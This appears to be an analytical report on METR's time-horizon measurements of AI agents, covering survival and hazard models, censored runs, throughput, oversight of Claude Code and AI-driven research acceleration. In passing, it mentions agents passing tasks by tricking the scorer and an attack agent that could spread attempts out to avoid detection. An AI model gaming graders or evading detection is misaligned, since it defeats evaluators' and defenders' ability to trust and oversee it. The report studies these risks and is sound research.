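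Longer tasks may not be harder in the way METR wants. Cotra points out that people can split most month-long software projects into parts and work on them in parallel, which is nearly impossible with an hour of debugging. If agents could split projects perfectly, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any length. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need.

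### The same problem at the bottom

Measuring the time horizon also requires tasks that weak models can pass. Without METR's 66 very short tasks, the error bars become extremely wide. METR argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the long-run trend is similar either way. This argument is fair for a trend fitted to many models, but not for a comparison of two models. Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time would be 5.6 months if GPT-2's horizon were 0.5 seconds and 7.0 months if it were 3 seconds.

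Even the newest models can all score zero on a task. On METR's evaluation-design task, every model would score zero on a count of useful evaluations, even though the staff distinguished newer models from those of a year earlier in their comments. A graded score can therefore show progress before any model passes. It can also show progress among models that pass, but only if the marking scale has room for work better than the pass mark.

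### Why METR reports no 99% horizons

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks has a 12% chance of passing all 20 tasks in a test, so a perfect score on a test that short is weak evidence of 99% reliability.

METR's estimate that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 diverse tasks of each length is consistent with a simple calculation. An agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 99%. Covering six bands of task length would require 1,800 tasks, about eight times the size of METR's 228-task suite.

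The tasks have to be diverse because an agent might pass 300 similar crossword puzzles and then fail on the first unfamiliar job. Under METR's weighting of task families, those 300 puzzles would count as only about 17 tasks.

Faulty tasks are a bigger obstacle. Suppose 2% of tasks are impossible to pass because the instructions omit necessary information or the scorer rejects correct answers. Even a perfect agent would then score only 98%. The table shows the effect on an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of β = 1.

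| Required success rate | Horizon with no faulty tasks | Horizon with 2% faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 6.3 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | None |

The faults barely change the 50% horizon, but they remove the 99% horizon altogether, and every other agent would lose its 99% horizon too. METR describes this as estimating the horizon of every model to be zero. (METR's usual curve has no ceiling below 100%, so it would still give a number, but that number would be an extrapolation.)

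Many benchmarks contain errors that keep even a model that answers every question correctly from scoring 100%. In MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee estimates that the highest score a model can legitimately reach is around 93%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and developers have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

METR's own suite has also needed many repairs. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the suite. METR says the removals and changes generally dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that agents could pass by tricking the scorer, or scoring mistakes. Many of these tasks may have worked well enough for measuring a 50% horizon, but measuring a 99% horizon requires a fault rate well below 1%.

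The remaining faults are hard to find because a broken task and a very difficult one can produce the same results. If every agent fails a task, a human success is good evidence that the task is possible. But Nguyen and Fithian note that some of METR's tasks lack valid human timings because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, evaluators have to inspect the instructions and the scorer by hand.

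METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If the curve's slope stays the same, they grow at the same rate regardless of how the agents' rare failures change.

### Runs that hit their limit

A strict time limit on each run can make a capable agent fail almost every task. Suppose an agent would pass 90% of a set of tasks given enough time, with a median time of six hours and σ = 0.8. With a one-hour limit, it would pass only about 1% of runs. On a test of 20 tasks it would most likely score zero, and the evaluator might conclude that the tasks were far beyond its ability.

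When the evaluator stops a run after an hour, its completion time is censored. To estimate the agent's usual time, we can combine finished and stopped runs in one likelihood:

$$L=\prod_{\text{finished}} f(t_i)\;\prod_{\text{stopped}} S(c_i)$$

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(c) is the survival probability, the chance that a run takes longer than its limit c. The best estimates are the values that maximize L.

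Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a 60-minute limit. Six finish, after 20, 25, 30, 35, 45 and 50 minutes, and the evaluator stops the other four. The geometric mean of the six finished times is about 33 minutes. Counting each stopped run as 60 minutes raises the mean to about 42, which is still too low because those runs needed more than 60 minutes.

If the times are log-normal with σ = 0.8, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the median is about 53 minutes. An agent with that median would exceed the limit on 44% of runs, close to the 40% in the example, whereas an agent with a median of 32 minutes would exceed it on only 22%. The finished runs alone fit the 32-minute median better, but with the stopped runs included, the ten results are about five times as probable under a median of 53 minutes.

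The sample median gives a rough estimate without a formula. The fifth and sixth shortest of the ten times are 45 and 50 minutes, so the median is 47.5 minutes, however long the stopped runs would have taken. This works as long as more than half of the runs finish.

The limit also hides whether the stopped runs would have succeeded. If five of the six finished runs are correct, scoring the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%. If all four stopped runs would eventually have succeeded, the rate is 90%. Without further assumptions, the rate without a limit could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For a stopped run, a joint model should therefore include the survival probability but no term for a right or wrong answer.

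Even this can be too generous. A log-normal distribution implies that every run would finish eventually, but an agent stuck in a loop may never finish. If a share π of runs would never end, the probability of a run exceeding the limit becomes

$$S^*(c)=\pi+(1-\pi)S(c)$$

With only one short limit, it is hard to tell a large π from a long median time. The evaluator can learn more by resuming a sample of the stopped runs with several times the original limit. If nearly all of them are still unfinished at the new limit, the problem is probably not a lack of time. If the limit is in tokens, the calculation should use tokens too, since the clock time when a run stops will vary with the server.

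If an agent submits a wrong answer or gives up after 20 minutes, the evaluator knows both the time and the result. A longer time limit would not have changed either, because the agent stopped on its own.

If an agent gives up after 20 minutes, recording its completion time as "longer than 20 minutes" treats the run as if someone had interrupted the agent while it was working towards a correct answer. The censored likelihood assumes that a stopped run would have continued like the other runs still in progress at that point. Agents often give up because they are doing worse than those runs, so the assumption would make them look slow but successful. Evaluators should record these runs as failures with known lengths.

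For a user with a one-hour deadline, both kinds of run are failures, because neither delivers a correct answer in time.

### People who don't finish

METR's human times have the same problem, because METR leaves out failed attempts. Suppose five engineers would need 2, 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours for a task, but the session ends after eight hours. Only the first three succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 3.6 hours. The mean for all five would be 6.0 hours, so leaving out the two slowest engineers makes the task look 39% shorter than it is.

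This makes agents look less capable. If an agent passes half of such tasks, METR would put its horizon at 3.6 hours instead of 6.0.

METR excludes failed human attempts because many failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but a censored likelihood handles those failures best. If an engineer leaves after three hours because of a family emergency, three hours is a fair lower bound on their completion time. Discarding the attempt biases the average downwards, since emergencies are more likely to interrupt long attempts than short ones. Wrong submissions from people or agents are harder to handle, because nobody knows how long they would have needed to find and correct their mistakes.

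METR uses the geometric mean, which is about 20% below the arithmetic mean. This is easier to defend than dropping failed attempts, which distorts both averages. If human times are log-normal, the geometric mean estimates the median, the time that half of people would beat. A manager budgeting for a hundred tasks needs the arithmetic mean instead, since the slowest attempts cost money too.

The size of the gap also roughly indicates how much people's times differ. For log-normal times, the arithmetic mean is exp(σ²/2) times the geometric mean, so METR's ratio of about 1.25 implies a σ of about 0.67. Someone one standard deviation slower than average takes almost twice as long as the typical person. Because each task has only about four attempts, and fewer successes, the true spread is probably larger.

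ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on METR's horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports METR's argument about growth rates.

Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. METR would then be underestimating recent agents' horizons by more than older agents', and so underestimating the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

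## Whether falling success on long tasks shows how agents fail

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, perhaps because a longer task gives them more chances to make a fatal mistake. If so, the shape of the decline might show whether mistakes come at a steady rate, become more frequent as the work goes on, or become less frequent after a difficult start. But METR scores only the finished work, so the data don't show when a run went wrong. Any conclusion about the middle of a task has to come from comparing tasks of different lengths.

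### Ord's half-life

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, describes failure by a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls in the same way as radioactivity:

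$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which serves as its half-life. The formula does not use the agent's own clock time. With h = 120 minutes, the agent passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks, so each additional two hours of task length halves its success rate. Its 80% horizon is 120 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 39 minutes, compared with 30 minutes on METR's logistic curve with β = 1.

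Ord explains the falling success rate by modelling a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If tasks are chains of steps, an agent's horizon can keep doubling while its accuracy on each step, already close to 100%, rises only slightly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent with accuracy p on every step has a 50% horizon of ln 0.5/ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%.

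Success can also fall with task length even if the agent doesn't face a series of risks along the way. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's duration as a rating, like a chess player's. With β = 1, METR's curve can be written as h/(h + t), the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a player of strength h beats one of strength t. A longer task is treated as a stronger opponent, and the formula doesn't describe when the agent fails. According to the essay, this model explains the data about as well as a constant hazard.

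### Weibull curves and a declining hazard

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has one more parameter, the shape k:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, it falls by 60% each time the human time grows tenfold. Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Adding a parameter always improves the fit somewhat, so Ord was persuaded by the finding that every model's k was significantly below 1.

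The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |

A declining hazard makes the agent better on long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. The Weibull curve and METR's curve are close in the middle, where most of the evidence is, and METR's fits slightly better overall. The curves differ much more at a 99% success rate. Ord reports an even larger gap at that level than the one in the table, with the Weibull horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

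Ord also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but it declined in much the same way. People's lower k suggested that they were better than AI at staying on course after the beginning of a task. With a two-hour horizon and k = 0.37, a person would pass 31% of eight-hour tasks, compared with the agent's 20%.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

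Suppose a test has one easy task and one hard task of each length. An agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

| Human time | Success on the easy task | Success on the hard task | Average | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
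| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones, where failures were always rarer. This makes its average hourly failure rate seem to fall from 30% to 16%, even though the agent did not become more reliable as it worked.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such a mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h across tasks. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

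$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

This is METR's curve with β = 1. Zhao proves that mixtures of constant hazards can produce METR's curve for any β up to 1 and a Weibull curve for any shape parameter up to 1.

A rising hazard can produce the same curves too. In Zhao's more general model, each task has its own difficulty, Z, and the agent's chance of success on it is

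$$p=\exp\!\left(-Z\,(t/s)^k\right)$$

where s sets the time scale and k is now the shape of the hazard within a single task. A METR curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with any k of 0.8 or more, so the hazard could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). Hamilton's fits therefore put a lower limit on k but don't show that it is below 1. More tasks wouldn't help if the agent attempted each one only once.

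Ord had already warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard look like a declining one. He also pointed out that the human results combine people of different abilities, which has the same effect. The low k for people may therefore be weak evidence of how any one person works.

### What repeated runs add

The agent in the example passes 53% of two-hour tasks. If both tasks were equally hard, it would pass the same one twice in a row 28% of the time (0.53²). Because one is harder, it passes the easy task twice in a row 66% of the time and the hard one 6% of the time, an average of 36%.

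This equals its success rate on a single run of a four-hour task. With a constant hazard, passing a two-hour task twice means getting through four hours of the same risk. In Zhao's model, the general rule is

$$P(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ both succeed})=S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

To estimate k, we find how many times longer a task must be for one run to succeed as often as two runs both succeed on the original task. This multiple is 2 if the hazard is constant, 3.2 if k = 0.6, and 1.4 if k = 2. When repeated runs agree more often, the multiple is smaller and the hazard seems to rise more.

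Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task in METR's data were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. If the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and runs were independent, only about 60% would have been unanimous. Tasks of the same length therefore seem to differ a good deal in difficulty, as the mixture argument requires.

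When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, no confidence interval in the main analyses lay entirely on the side of a declining hazard. For GPT-5 on the 228-task suite, the multiple was about 1.4, which corresponds to a k of about 2.2. Nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard, but none of the ten did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The data therefore give little support to a declining hazard, and the evidence for a rising one depends on including tasks with estimated times.

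The method also assumes that runs on the same task are independent. If a faulty server spoils all six runs of a task, their agreement will look like evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao checked this by comparing runs started at different times. Only five of the ten models had enough of these runs, and the intervals for three of those five still included only rising hazards.

Difficulty per minute must also be distributed in the same way at every task length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, ranging from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. The average score, with credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. If a suite's long tasks are mostly software and its short ones mostly documents, success will fall with length partly because the work has changed.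 (Zhao's result for the ten models was the same when only HCAST tasks were included, so METR's mix of task collections doesn't explain it.)

### Whether a long task starts out harder

The hardest assumption to check is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of two-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it might have an 80% chance of getting through the first hour and a 50% chance of getting through the second, which would be a rising hazard. Or it might have a 63% chance in each hour, because two-hour tasks are harder from the start. Both cases give a 40% success rate. Zhao proves that final results usually can't distinguish between them, however many runs there are. The exceptions are results that no single chain of steps could produce, such as a higher success rate on the longer version of a task.

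Zhao therefore tested the assumption on a task where every step could be checked. A model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step had to multiply its last result by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The shorter version was the first half of the longer one. Each of the four experiments had 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. Zhao finalized the tests and the analysis code before seeing the results, but did not submit them to an outside registry.

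In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the two versions shared:

| Model and experiment | Steps requested | Fall in runs with all shared steps right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication with the pilot's settings | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication with recommended settings | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
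| Qwen3-8B, third experiment | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but 573 of 800 did when it had 48. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

The longer version also came with longer lists. To separate the effect of longer lists from that of more steps, Zhao gave the models the long lists but told them to output only the first half of the values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points. This was more than the total fall of 9.5 points in that experiment because the extra instruction seemed to help slightly. Asking for more steps with the same lists lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b,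 the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point fall, and asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, which is tiny compared with the documents and code that agents often read before starting a long job.

A stronger model shows a similar effect on unrelated questions. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, chose science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly three times out of three. When they put ten in one prompt, its accuracy fell by about 7 points. Li and colleagues think models spread their reasoning too thinly across the questions. In the open models and datasets they tested, the reasoning per question was typically proportional to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions, so each of ten questions got about 29% of the reasoning it would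 get alone. This doesn't seem to explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step on the longer version.

### Evidence from inside the run

Zhao's step-by-step records also make it possible to test for a constant hazard within the same problems. If the hazard is constant, a model's chance of getting all 48 steps of a problem right is the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate over 48 steps was 50 to 63 percentage points below this prediction, and gpt-oss-20b's success rate over 96 steps was 13 points below. On at least some problems, then, the hazard was higher in the second half.

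Sinha and colleagues found one way this can happen. They gave models a word at each turn, and the models had to look up its value and add it to a running total. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even for models that almost never got the first turn wrong. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, as if the models were imitating their own mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect. The results show that the way a model fails can depend on whether it reasons at each step, although these accuracies aren't quite hazard rates because they include turns after an error.

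Agents that use tools are harder to study because few of their steps have a single right answer. Khanal and colleagues look for "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour stops making sense, by flagging sudden rises in the variety of its last five tool calls. Stronger models had the most meltdowns, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. But this measure would miss one of the most common kinds of breakdown, in which an agent gets stuck repeating one call, because the calls don't vary. It may also count some legitimate changes of approach as meltdowns.

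### Predicting success on longer tasks

For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, the longest today, the predicted success rate on a 167-hour task is 1% under a constant hazard, 13% under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and 19% under METR's curve with β = 0.8. Results on month-long tasks would help to choose between these curves, but would not show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a ten-hour job, and its owner wants to give it a similar 40-hour job. In Zhao's model, its chance of success would be 79% if k = 0.6, 66% if the hazard is constant and 19% if k = 2. The owner can't determine which to expect from METR's published horizons. If the longer job also makes the first ten hours harder, the chance of success could be lower than a constant hazard would suggest.

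Evaluators could narrow the range by checking an agent's work at fixed points and by giving it some tasks both alone and as the first part of a longer job. The results would also show whether splitting up the work helps. With a constant hazard, four ten-hour jobs in a row have the same 66% chance of all succeeding as one 40-hour job, so splitting helps only if the owner can retry the parts that fail. With k = 2, splitting raises the chance from 19% to 66%. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a problem as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. To get the same benefit, an owner must be able to tell whether the work is correct at each handover.

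## What time reveals about the risk from autonomous agents

A success rate is the chance that a single run works. The harm an agent can do, whether by mistake or through misuse, also depends on how many runs fit into a day, whether people can step in before a run finishes, and how long the agent works unsupervised. The two agents from the beginning of the report both succeed on 60% of runs, but a company would have far less time to defend itself against the six-minute agent than against the two-hour one.

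### Attempts per day

In eight hours, an agent that takes two hours per run can make four runs and, at a 60% success rate, completes 2.4 tasks on average. An agent with the same success rate that takes six minutes per run can make 80 runs and completes 48 tasks on average. Its throughput, the number of successful completions per unit of clock time, is 20 times as high.

Speed also shortens the wait for a success on a single task. If an automatic check shows whether each run worked, and every run has the same independent 60% chance of success, an agent needs an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, runs to succeed. That takes the two-hour agent about 3.3 hours and the six-minute agent ten minutes.

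Fast retries matter even more when success is rare. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of breaking into a system. In eight hours, the six-minute agent has a 98% chance (1 − 0.95⁸⁰) of getting in at least once, while the two-hour agent has a 19% chance. An evaluator who ran either agent six times would see no successes 74% of the time, and might report that the agent couldn't do the task.

A fast agent can retry more often, but retries don't help with tasks it always fails. Suppose an agent always passes a third of its tasks, always fails another third, and passes the rest 80% of the time, roughly the pattern METR saw in GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. Its success rate is 60%, but it can never complete more than 67% of the tasks, however many times it retries. If it instead had an independent 60% chance of passing each task on every run, it would complete 84% of them within two runs.

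If a company's network is beyond an agent's ability, retrying the attack is useless, but other companies are still at risk. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to another after one failed run, so the number of runs an agent can complete in a given time still matters.

Speed also helps an agent less if a person has to check its work. A hacking agent finds out at once whether a password works, but a person may need 15 minutes to tell whether a chemical recipe or a piece of research makes sense. At that rate, one person can check 32 results in eight hours, and about 19 of them will be correct. This cuts the fast agent's lead over the slow one from 20-fold to eightfold.

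### Whether people can respond in time

An attacker can raise throughput by running more slow agents, but this doesn't make any single run faster. Twenty copies of the two-hour agent have the same throughput as one six-minute agent. If each run takes about two hours, a security team that gets an alarm when the attack begins and needs 30 minutes to lock the intruder out can stop all 20. The six-minute agent makes five runs in those 30 minutes and has a 99% chance of at least one success. A team that could respond in five minutes would stop both kinds of agent. A change in speed therefore matters most when it makes an agent faster than its defenders.

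The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described real attacks that became worse without becoming more sophisticated. On 24 November, the agency said that more attackers had been using agents since September, built from hacking software that security teams originally used to test their own defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran this software on cheap open models or on resold access to commercial ones.

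According to the NCSC, these agents work faster than human attackers without such tools, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They exploit no new weaknesses, and their tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

This is good evidence that harm can grow even if agents can't do anything new. It is weaker evidence about the effect of speed alone, because the attacks also became cheaper and more persistent. If each attack took as long as before but cost a tenth as much, attackers would probably still launch more of them. The NCSC's account doesn't separate these effects or give any completion times.

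The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that future software may be stealthier. An agent that spread its attempts over a week to avoid detection would look slow in a timed test but could be more dangerous than one that made the same attempts in an hour.

Defenders can use fast agents too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, points out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But a fix protects a company only once someone installs it. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects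 AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Few public cyber evaluations seem to report how long agents take to break in. The times in Cybench, for example, are from the first human solvers. A security team would learn more from how long the agent takes to reach each stage of an attack, such as getting a first password or taking control of a server. The team could then compare those times with how long it needs to notice and respond.

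### Calendar time and total work

When many agents work at once, the time a job takes doesn't show how much work it took. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

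The system finished the work in 88 hours, so other people might have little warning if someone used a similar system for something harmful. The work took 880,000 agent-hours, which gives an idea of who could afford to do so. With 100 agents, it would take about a year. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars, or roughly $1 to $11 per agent-hour.

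Adding agents shortens only the work that they can share. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that after the 88 hours spent finding the proof, the agents spent another 17 on formal verification. If ten times as many agents had found the proof in a tenth of the time, but verification had still taken 17 hours, the whole job would have taken about 26 hours instead of 105, which is only about four times as fast.

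These figures are not time horizons, since nobody had solved the problem before and there was no human completion time to measure. The result still matters for judging risk, because a large group of agents can finish a project in days when one agent could not finish it in a useful time.

### How long agents run without anyone stepping in

The damage a mistake can do depends partly on how long the agent continues before a person notices. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked unattended and found that very few stretches reached 45 minutes. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users doubled, or because people returned from holidays to more narrowly defined work.

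How long an agent runs unattended is a poor measure of risk unless we also know how fast it acts. In 45 unattended minutes, an agent that takes an action every five seconds takes 540 actions, and one that takes an action every second takes 2,700. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API, which customers use to build their own agents, appeared to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, the slower agent would take about four irreversible actions in that time, and the faster one about 22. The 0.8% is an average over many kinds of use, so the figures for any particular agent could be very different.

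Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works only if they can react before an action takes effect, so it will become less reliable as agents get faster.

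People were also less involved in more complex work. On the public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as finding previously unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

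A longer unattended run can also be a sign that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people had simply stopped checking, we would not expect success to rise. But the rare sessions where an agent does something harmful matter most for risk, and we can learn little about them from the average success rate.

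### How fast a company improves its models

METR has also estimated the speed of a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, compares how fast Anthropic is improving its models with its earlier pace. The comparison is in calendar time, so a doubled pace means achieving in one year what used to take two.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

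The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

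The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress for strong models as for weak ones.

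Readers can't check much of the remaining evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are among the redacted material. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on whether AI is now speeding up its own development, which is the question that matters most for risk.

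Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on this kind of speed. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company says that it "may imminently meet" it. The public index can't be used to determine which is right, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2.

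The exact number still affected what the public was told. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

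#### Faster at what

Claims about how much AI speeds up research are often based on different measures. Anthropic counts the code its engineers merge, while METR (2026) surveyed people in May about how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. Cotra works out how much faster researchers would have to be to produce the doubled pace of progress.

| What AI speeds up or increases | Estimated factor | Source |
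|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Speed of work, by people's own estimates | 3 | METR's survey |
| Value of work, by people's own estimates | 1.4–2 | METR's survey |
| Research labour at Anthropic | about 10 | Cotra |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models | about 2 | METR's assessment |

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) converts it into a gain for researchers with a standard economic formula:

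$$\text{uplift}=M^{\beta}$$

M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps only with coding.

Cotra's estimate is higher because it starts with a doubling of the overall pace of progress and works backwards to the labour required. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or perhaps 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because improvements get harder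 to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

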